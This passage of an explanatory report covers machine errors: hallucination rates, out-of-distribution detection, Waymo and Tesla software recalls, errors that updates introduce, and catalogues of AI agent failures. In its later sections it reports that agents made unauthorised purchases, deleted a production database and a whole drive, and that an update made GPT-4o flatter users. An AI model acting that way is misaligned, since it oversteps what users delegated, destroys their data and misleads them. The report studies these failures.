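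Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so a hedge is some sign of error, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often be misled. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also had to correct 247 of their own labels after the first scoring.

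The form of the question matters too. In *PhantomBench* (2026), when a question assumed that a made-up concept existed, models invented a meaning for it 33.4 per cent of the time. When asked directly whether the concept existed, they were wrong 16.2 per cent of the time. So the models could often reject a concept when asked about it directly and still define it when the question assumed it was real. Leading questions mislead people in a similar way.

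Rates in the same test ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. However, the models that declined more questions about imaginary concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so some of their apparent doubt was a general reluctance to answer rather than a response to unfamiliar concepts.

Models often fail to express doubt even when given the option. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical questions for which the correct answer was unavailable but "insufficient information" was an option. GPT-4o chose that option more often than any other model tested, but in only 38.2 per cent of cases.

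### Engineered substitutes for hesitation

If a model's own confidence is a poor warning, engineers can add another, such as a detector that scores each input and uses a threshold to flag those that look unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reviews many such methods.

Hein and colleagues trained a network to give low confidence on random noise and on the most misleading variations of that noise, which helped it detect some unfamiliar pictures but not others. Their detector used the network's confidence to judge whether a picture was familiar, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures. Before the training, it also accepted 78 per cent of pictures of house numbers as familiar. Afterwards it accepted 12 per cent, and the network was as accurate as before on its original task. But for photographs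 of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training pictures, the share stayed at 71 per cent.

The threshold also produces false alarms. A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs rejects the other 5 per cent. In software that ran the detector ten times a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car that slowed each time would be undriveable. As with phantom braking, reducing the false alarms would mean missing more inputs that really are unfamiliar.

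Another approach is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, groups of networks gave the most reliable confidence figures on most measures when the data differed from the training data, and groups of five gave most of the benefit of larger ones. The same idea works with a single language model. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and withheld the answer when the two differed, which reduced errors but also lost some right answers.

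However, agreement between networks is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because networks trained on the same pictures make many of the same errors, as the experiments on error consistency found. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a drawback in a car that has to decide several times a second.

A third substitute is to have the machine request help from a person. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff for this, and the car can stop or wait while one of them looks at its camera images. This comes closest to human hesitation, but it failed on a large scale in December 2025.

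### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and affected 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025).

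Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars, which are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. With so many signals out at once, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

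Requests can back up quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

The remote staff were a good safeguard when one car needed help, but not when the same condition made many cars request it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units or safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Human drivers also hesitated at the dark signals, but each could resolve the doubt alone by looking at the other drivers. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam because they may need to move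 certain cars first.

The account comes from Waymo, the company responsible, which gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays and attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the outage. Its explanation of the stopped cars is still plausible, because Waymo admits a flaw in its own procedures. It had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small and had not adjusted them as the fleet grew.

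Waymo temporarily paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over. It then began updating the software with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars would cross dark signals "more decisively". The update should reduce the backlog in the next outage, partly because the cars will request fewer checks, but some of the omitted checks might have caught an error. Waymo could instead keep the checks and have the cars wait at the kerb.

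### Can engineers narrow the gap?

The evidence suggests that engineers can make machines hesitate more in unfamiliar conditions. Hein and colleagues proved that an older kind of network, which bases its scores on how close an input is to its training examples, gives nearly equal confidence to every class when the input is far from all of them. They thought common networks would need a different architecture to do the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes such a change, adding an extra class whose score overtakes the others as the input moves away from the training data. The rise in language models' best net score from near 0 to 54 within a year is stronger evidence because it comes from products people use.

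How far the gap will narrow depends on the kind of unfamiliarity. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can avoid giving false answers to questions with no available answer by declining to respond. Declining works when the question itself shows what is missing, but it is much harder when the input looks ordinary and only its meaning has changed, as with photographs of objects outside the ten classes. People have the same weakness, but they can often notice from the consequences that something is wrong and reconsider.

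Driving software needs that second chance too, because a warning helps only if it changes what the car does next. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed before it entered the floodwater, which a passenger might have taken as a sign that it would stop.

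## Does knowledge of a machine's errors survive a software update?

A passenger who followed the news of the San Antonio flood could have learned that a Waymo car may slow for deep water without stopping. Five months later Waymo was running software there that detects floodwater, so this may no longer have been true. Waymo routinely updates its software, and it began replacing its driverless release of 20 August 2025 after eleven weeks. By contrast, the control errors that Fitts and Jones recorded among pilots in the 1940s still fitted the old categories when Flach and colleagues checked four decades later.

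People also change through practice, illness and age, but a driver who takes a course in motorway driving does not usually become worse at stopping for school buses. Retrained software can improve in one kind of scene and get worse in another, because training adjusts the same numbers inside a network for every kind of scene. In hand-written software, improving one part can similarly cause errors in another part that relies on it.

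### Errors that an update adds

Researchers use the term negative flip for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In an invented example, engineers run both versions of a model on the same 10,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
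| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update raises accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent. It corrects 300 errors and adds 200, so half of the new version's 400 errors are missing from a catalogue compiled for the old one. The catalogue also has 300 entries for errors that no longer happen.

Knowledge of the old version's errors is still useful after the update. The two versions share 200 errors, whereas they would share only about 20 if they erred independently. A tester who reran just the 500 old failures would find half of the remaining errors with a twentieth of the work. Finding the other half means rerunning the 9,500 successes too. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the errors are new, because a rise from 95 to 96 per cent could involve anywhere from 0 to 400 negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

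Negative flips do the most harm to people who have learned which errors a machine makes. Suppose a person knows which 500 cases the old version gets wrong, corrects all of them and accepts every other answer without checking, so that no errors get through. After the update, the person still checks only those 500 cases and misses 200 new errors, although the machine is more accurate than before.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues gave volunteers advice from a simulated AI system, and the volunteers learned from experience when to accept it. An update that made the system more accurate could reduce how well person and machine performed together if the new errors fell where the volunteers had learned to trust it. Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on real data, including data on hospital deaths and credit risk, with a penalty for each new error. The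 penalty made the updates more compatible with the earlier version, usually with some loss of accuracy.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new network partly to imitate the old one, with extra weight on pictures that the old one had classified correctly. Averaging the answers of several networks also helped, but the developer then has to run all of them. If a new network copies the old one too closely, it keeps more of the old errors, and the catalogue lasts longer partly because the machine has improved less.

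### Chatbots that change without notice

These experiments let researchers compare both versions. Chatbot users often cannot, because the company may replace the model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

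The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in that test was prime. They argued that the model had mostly changed its default answer, which made the drop look like a lost ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added as many non-primes and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84 to 51 per cent. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent on that list.

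Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection about programming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered had dropped from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, so the model might have been just as good at programming. This is a sound point about ability, but any product that ran the code directly would still have broken.

Updates can surprise developers too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Ezell and colleagues use the case to show how hard it can be to trace the cause of such a change. OpenAI hypothesised that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have played a part in "tipping the scales". If that is right, testing each change separately would not have revealed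 the problem. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI later reported that its tests and trials with users had gone well, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A machine's error rate can change while the kind of error it makes stays the same. In autumn 2026, a designer relying on Artificial Analysis's results from a year earlier would have greatly overestimated how often the leading language model invents an answer, but would have been right to expect that it sometimes does.

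### Tesla's false braking of October 2021

On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent owners a new test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla returned cars to the previous version, released a correction within about two days, and then recalled the software in 11,704 cars.

Tesla traced the fault to communication between two chips in the car's computer. When the car woke from certain standby modes, the networks that process camera images could run less regularly on one of the chips. The software then misjudged the speed of other vehicles and braked for a collision that was not going to happen. A test that began with the computer already running normally would have missed this, however many roads and vehicles it included.

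This error was easier to handle than the phantom braking that NHTSA investigated from 2022 to 2026, because it began with one release and the previous release was a safe alternative. Going back to an earlier version is a protection that human drivers lack, but it works only if the developer notices the error quickly and the old version does not have a worse one.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, these features did not interfere with waiting for school buses until the release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting for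 a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

This is an example of a negative flip in driving. Each part had a sensible purpose, and the older part went wrong only after engineers changed the part it relied on. A reviewer who examined only the new prediction method might have found no problem.

The first event Waymo later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and wrote a correction, which Waymo sent to its cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

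According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district in Texas complained that five of the 19 school bus violations it had documented came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some cars did not have the correction until 17 November, so those five violations do not show that it failed.

The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss, but at least one had a different cause. The NTSB (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried remote staff about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had requested help at the right moment, and the agent made the error. A catalogue that listed only "passes stopped school buses" would group this event with the August fault, although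 changing the software's priorities would not have prevented it.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

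That "most" of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it appears. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the inquiry began nearly a year later. If just over half of the incidents fell in the longer period, the weekly rate dropped by roughly three-quarters, even after allowing for school holidays. Public attention had also grown, so witnesses were probably more likely to report a violation. The incidents still show that the remedy did not end the violations.

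### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began using freeways in three metropolitan areas in November 2025. Its report to NHTSA on a June 2026 recall lists 13 entries into construction zones that spring. In six of them, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

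On 18 May, after those measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It stopped freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.

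The June update was broader than the April measures. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The company told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

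By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November from the new recall documents. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

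Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed off by cones. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety".

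On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for how its cars respond to officers directing traffic. Press accounts give different vehicle counts. The Machine Record, a database of AI incidents, noted a report of 3,871 vehicles, the figure from the June recall. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall and says the vehicles have Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation system. The larger figure is more plausible because the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

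None of these freeway entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn. The rate per mile could have fallen considerably more, because Waymo's fleet and freeway service had both grown, but the reports do not include the miles driven. Three rounds of changes had not eliminated the error, so a note written in April that these cars sometimes drive into closed freeway lanes would still have been correct in November, although a note that the trouble was ramp-closure signs in Phoenix would have been out of date within a month.

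### Checks after an update

Developers usually test each new version on a library of recorded and simulated scenes before release. A careful developer compares the results scene by scene, because the total score can improve despite negative flips, and holds back a version that newly fails a dangerous scene. Gradual release adds some protection, since an unexpected error appears in a few cars before it reaches the whole fleet.

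Regulators mostly check the update process. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires carmakers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved and, if it does, go back to the authority. The regulation also requires records of which software each vehicle has. A catalogue of errors needs these records too, because an error without a version number soon becomes hard to interpret. The regulation does not set a list of scenes that every new version must pass.

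The United States does not apply this regulation, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo had finished correcting its cars, an agency email was still asking whether the company had developed an appropriate fix (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A company that recalls a vehicle must describe the remedy. When Waymo reported only interim restrictions for its flood recall, NHTSA (2026) told it to supply that description in an amended report. But the description need not include enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether the remedy works. Waymo's report on the school buses refers to "successful validation" without describing the tests or their results.

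California can ask for more, because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the state considers lifting the freeway ban. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after corrective actions for those in May, which may explain why it asked for evidence of the cars' behaviour.

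Repeat tests can miss rare errors. Suppose that a new version wrongly passes one in every 2,000 stopped school buses, and that the developer's test library contains 500 such encounters. Even if the developer runs the test perfectly, the chance that it reveals no violation is about 78 per cent. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses on each school day, it will commit a violation about once every four school days.

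The library is also a record of past problems. After April, Waymo could have tested every ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and still not tested a gap between cones in California. Software tests would not have caught the remote agent's wrong answer either. Unchanged software can also become less safe when its surroundings change. For example, during the San Francisco power cut, confirmation checks designed for a small fleet produced more requests than the staff could answer.

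### What carries over between versions

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November.

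Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history when it changed her classification, and Cruise's lost track of a woman who was under the car. Waymo's case differs somewhat because the missing information was an instruction rather than a position. The three systems came from different companies over eight years, yet each car stopped taking something into account once its software no longer had a continuous record of it. An engineer who had studied the two earlier crashes would have had good reason to test what a car does when an officer disappears behind a lorry.

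Knowledge this general survives an update much better than a list of failed cases does, but it only suggests what to test in the next version, without showing whether that version will fail or how often. Some protections need only this general knowledge. Road crews often park a heavy truck behind the cones because drivers stray into closed lanes, and the truck also protects the workers from a robotaxi, whichever software version it is running.

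## What catalogues of machine errors exist, and do they help designers?

Several groups have now published lists of machine errors, covering AI agents, image recognition and driving. An engineer who knows about other companies' crashes can test for similar failures, such as what a car does when a police officer disappears behind a lorry. Designers of aircraft instruments could find the same kind of knowledge in the list of pilot errors that Fitts and Jones published.

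Designers can use four tests to decide whether to trust a catalogue of machine errors. People who apply the catalogue separately should file the same event under the same entry. New events should fit the existing entries. Each entry should suggest what to change, and the catalogue should help to predict which systems will fail, or when.

Classifications of human error only partly pass these tests. Researchers who checked HFACS, a scheme for tracing the causes of accidents, have found agreement between coders ranging from strong to poor. Fitts and Jones's categories have lasted better for control errors than for errors in reading instruments. Some entries led directly to remedies, such as the wheel-shaped landing-gear control. The classifications are weakest at prediction, given Woods and Cook's doubts about foreseeing when errors will occur.

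### Lists that began with imagined failures

In 2019 Microsoft published one of the industry's earliest lists of machine-learning failures (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). It covered deliberate attacks, such as adversarial examples, and failures that occur without an attacker, such as distribution shift. The list predates today's AI agents and is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 Microsoft worked with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on a matrix of security failures, which has since become MITRE ATLAS.

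In April 2025 Microsoft released a list of ways AI agents can fail. According to its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the list was produced by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. It analysed existing agents and others that it expected to appear later.

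Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had already argued that the method suits AI poorly. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and analysing parts separately can miss failures that arise only when they work together. Khlaaf also objects that lists of possible harms do not show how likely each one is in a particular product, or how to look for it. Microsoft seems to have used the method to generate ideas rather than to calculate rates, so the objection about likelihood is more serious here.

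A year of test attacks on real agents supplied some of the missing evidence. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the attacks confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed unanticipated failures. Microsoft did not identify the falsified predictions, although doing so would have helped designers who had already guarded against those failures. The update added seven categories. At least two cover technology that spread after the first version, namely agents that operate a computer through its screen and a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

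### Lists that began with recorded failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from records instead. They studied systems in which several language-model agents with different roles exchange messages to complete a task. One of these, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmer and tester. Six experts read 150 traces (complete logs of runs), which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until further reading produced no new kinds of failure.

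MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy) is a catalogue of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. In one trace, an agent that handled phone contacts did not tell its supervisor agent what format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly. In MAST, this failure is called "information withholding". A language model used the catalogue to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. Needless repetition of steps made up 15.7 per cent of the failures it found, and information withholding 0.85 per cent.

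The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, the two largest public incident databases for AI researchers, collect publicly reported cases with summaries and links to news stories. They list events rather than error forms, so somebody has to find the patterns. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using a June 2026 snapshot of 3,754 records. They searched for cases involving agents, checked the reports behind each one and kept 695.

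Wang and colleagues developed 12 failure modes from a collection of cases to describe breakdowns between a person and an agent. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This is a "boundary violation" because the agent did more than the user had delegated. In a case of "no timely intervention", a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The collection also includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Wang and colleagues classified the crash as dependency on the agent, so part of this catalogue of machine errors describes the human supervisor.

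The databases do not record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result, and later sorting cannot recover this information. They also differ in which incidents they collect. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

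### Hazards for cameras and cars

Published work on driving mostly gives developers a method for making their own list of machine errors. One such method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from chemical engineering. A team goes through a plant's design and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity. For example, "no flow" in a cooling pipe leads the team to ask what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

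CV-HAZOP, which researchers in Austria published in 2015, applies the guide words to computer vision. Its developers went through everything that affects an image, including the light, the air, the objects, the camera and the software. For example, combining "no" with an object's texture gives a blank white wall, where a program that estimates distance by matching points between two cameras has nothing to match.

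The list has hundreds of entries. They came from reasoning rather than crash records, but the developers then checked them against standard test images. Several programs that estimate distance did worse where a listed hazard was present.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers cars that are unsafe although nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a programming bug. Developers following ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the features of a situation that set off hazardous behaviour. In the San Antonio flood, the triggering condition was deep water on a fast road, and a search for faulty components might have found none. Each developer has to compile its own list of triggering conditions for its own vehicle.

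ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to the AI components of road vehicles. It also addresses training and testing data, so a developer has to consider whether the data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires.

An invented entry for phantom braking shows how such a list can lead to a design change. An engineer applies "more" to the contrast of a shadow and gets a dark patch with a hard edge, like the shadow of a bridge on a pale road in strong sun. The hazardous behaviour is hard braking at 70 mph, and the possible harm is a collision from behind.

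The engineers then record 1,000 passes under bridges with the sun at different angles, and the car brakes falsely in 12 of them. They also place a dark tyre in the shade for another 1,000 passes, because a change that stops the false braking might make the software miss a real obstacle. The software misses the tyre five times.

A shadow has no height, so the engineers add a check that uses successive images to estimate whether the dark patch rises above the road. When they repeat both sets of passes, false braking falls from 12 to 2, but missed tyres rise from 5 to 6. The car will meet far more bridge shadows than tyres, so before deciding whether to keep the change, the engineers need to know how often each occurs and how much harm each error does. The entry should then record the condition, both sets of tests and the software version, so engineers can repeat the tests on the next release.

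### Do coders agree?

Researchers who built catalogues from records measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means complete agreement.

| Material | Coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MAST, final rounds of development | Three experts | 0.88 |
| MAST, systems not used to build it | Human experts | 0.79 |
| MAST, traces kept back for checking | Language model with worked examples, against experts | 0.77 |
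| The same | Language model without examples, against experts | 0.58 |
| Human-agent failures, 139 incidents | Two researchers | 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the mode |

These figures are high, but they come from people who had worked on the definitions. The MAST experts labelled five traces at a time, discussed every disagreement and revised the catalogue before the next round. The two researchers who coded the 139 incidents had already been through more than 16 rounds of revision. Outsiders with only the written definitions would probably agree less.

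The language model's labels need more caution. It matched the experts on 94 per cent of decisions, but most modes are absent from any one trace, so a labeller that usually answered "no" would also score well. It found 77 per cent of the failures the experts had marked, and was wrong about roughly one in six of the failures it marked. The choice of model may also matter, because in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, language models that judged the same outputs using the same definitions could disagree about the cause of a failure. The MAST percentages for 1,642 traces depend on a single model's judgement.

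### Do new cases fit?

Wang and colleagues checked their coverage by sampling 280 incidents that their search had left out. They found 23 that belonged in the collection, and all 23 fitted existing modes. This is a good result, but the incidents came from the same databases, and a mode that occurs once in 100 cases could easily be missing from a sample of 23.

Broad entries also make it easier for a catalogue to cover more incidents. "Boundary violation" applies to 261 of the 695 incidents, including the unwanted egg purchase and a case in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional portrait. Requiring confirmation before any purchase would have prevented the egg purchase but not the changes to the portrait.

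MAST has narrower entries, but other researchers have already found limits to what they cover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which groups of agents made forecasts. Two cases fitted, but in the third, agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint, which no single entry described well.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that do not share their working records. Some of these failures, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful ability, have no counterpart in MAST. Three MAST modes, including needless repetition of steps, presuppose a shared process and so do not arise among these agents.

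### Do the entries lead to remedies?

Cemri and colleagues suggest remedies for each of MAST's three groups of failures, such as clearer roles for problems of system design, rather than one for each of the 14 modes. They also tried some repairs in ChatDev, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers changed the instructions so that only the senior agent could end it, and told the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0 per cent (eight tasks) to 34.4 per cent (11 tasks). When they instead made the agents repeat their work until the chief technology officer agent had approved it, the rate reached 40.6 per cent (13 tasks).

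The two repairs raised ChatDev's score on a standard set of programming problems from 89.6 per cent to 90.3 and 91.5 per cent, gains that Cemri and colleagues do not consider substantial. In a separate system for solving mathematics problems, a new arrangement of agents raised accuracy from 84.25 to 88.83 per cent with one language model and made no significant difference with another. These results do not show how much the catalogue contributed, because a developer who read the same traces without it might have made the same repairs.

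Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research*, report that matching the repair to the type of error brought more consistent gains across language models. They adapted Reason's idea of levels and sorted the models' errors into gaps in knowledge, faults in reasoning and difficulty with complex inputs. The mix varied by task, with knowledge gaps accounting for 58.4 per cent of errors when models assigned medical notes to specialties, and faults in reasoning for 75.3 per cent on a legal reasoning task.

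Corrections aimed at the most common types of error raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points across five models. They helped little when a model was already more than 85 per cent accurate, and driving a car requires far higher accuracy than that. Zhao and Liu tested their own method, and only on text classification.

These two experiments come closest to showing that using a catalogue reduces failures. No published trial seems to have compared developers who used one with similar developers who did not, either for AI agents or for the driving standards. The evidence on human error is not much better, since the fame of the wheel-shaped control depends largely on Roscoe's recollection.

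For some entries, the remedy follows from the wording. To address "no timely intervention", a design team has to decide how long a user should have to stop an action before it takes effect, and whether the user can undo it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A designer could let the agent delete files only in ways that leave a copy.

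### Can a catalogue predict?

Some of the predictions in Microsoft's agent list proved correct. The first version included the failure of human approval as a safeguard, and testers exploited this weakness more consistently than any other in the following year. One reason was that people who receive many approval requests stop examining them, which designers could also have predicted from a catalogue of human error. However, Microsoft both wrote the list and ran the tests, and testers tend to find the failures they look for.

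A useful prediction from MAST would be that a run showing a certain mode is likely to fail. Cemri and colleagues report that "information withholding" appeared only in failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, and describe it as a critical fault. But the percentages are consistent with the mode appearing once in 30 runs of each system. Incorrect verification was common in successful runs too.

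*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, gives a different result. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. If half of all runs failed, about 83 per cent of the runs with this label would be failures. Needless repetition appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs and 59 per cent of successful ones, so only about 55 per cent of the runs with that label would be failures. The result for incorrect verification may be partly circular, because an agent that accepts a wrong answer has by definition checked it badly.

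A catalogue entry can be a good warning in one system and a poor one in another, partly because the systems are designed differently. With the same language model, MetaGPT had at least 60 per cent fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures. MetaGPT gives its agents detailed operating procedures, while ChatDev has separate stages for testing and review, so a developer could have guessed this pattern from the two designs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that such predictions can be made from a system's specification, but three cases are limited evidence.

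### Human words for machine errors

Many entries use words that describe people. Agents "withhold" information, "ignore" one another and fail to "ask for clarification". Cemri and colleagues even attribute some coordination failures to a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to judge what somebody else knows. These words are convenient because analysts can apply them without special training and they suggest known remedies. A team that forgets to share information can use a checklist, and requiring certain items in every message may help agents too.

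The words can also lead an analyst to the wrong cause. Ezell and colleagues guard against this by using "cognitive error" only for an observable flaw. Wang and colleagues likewise based their modes on evidence in the reports rather than on presumed intentions. After the coding agent deleted the company's database, it generated "I violated every principle I was given." A person's confession can be evidence of what they were thinking, but a language model can generate such a sentence whatever caused the deletion. An investigator would learn more from the agent's access. It held a credential that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also let it delete the database.

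MAST shows how much the wording of an entry can matter. If an agent does not use a fact that another agent had, the second agent may never have sent it, the first may have received it and not acted on it, or the system may have cut it from the text that the first agent could process. Each cause needs a different repair. For example, reminding an agent to pay attention to other agents does not help if the system has already deleted the message. With an entry such as "the agent's output did not use the fact", the analyst does not assume any of these causes, and the trace may show which one is right.

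## Do logs and replay make machine errors easier to study than human ones?

A trace contains everything that two AI agents sent each other, but researchers have no such record of a human operator. At Halden, researchers watched crews in a simulator but had to infer what each operator understood.

Driving software can store its sensor readings, how it classified objects, the paths it predicted and the commands it sent to the brakes. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements, which investigators used to build their timeline. Engineers can also restore the software to its state before the error and rerun it with one thing changed, which is impossible with a human operator.

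### Two kinds of replay

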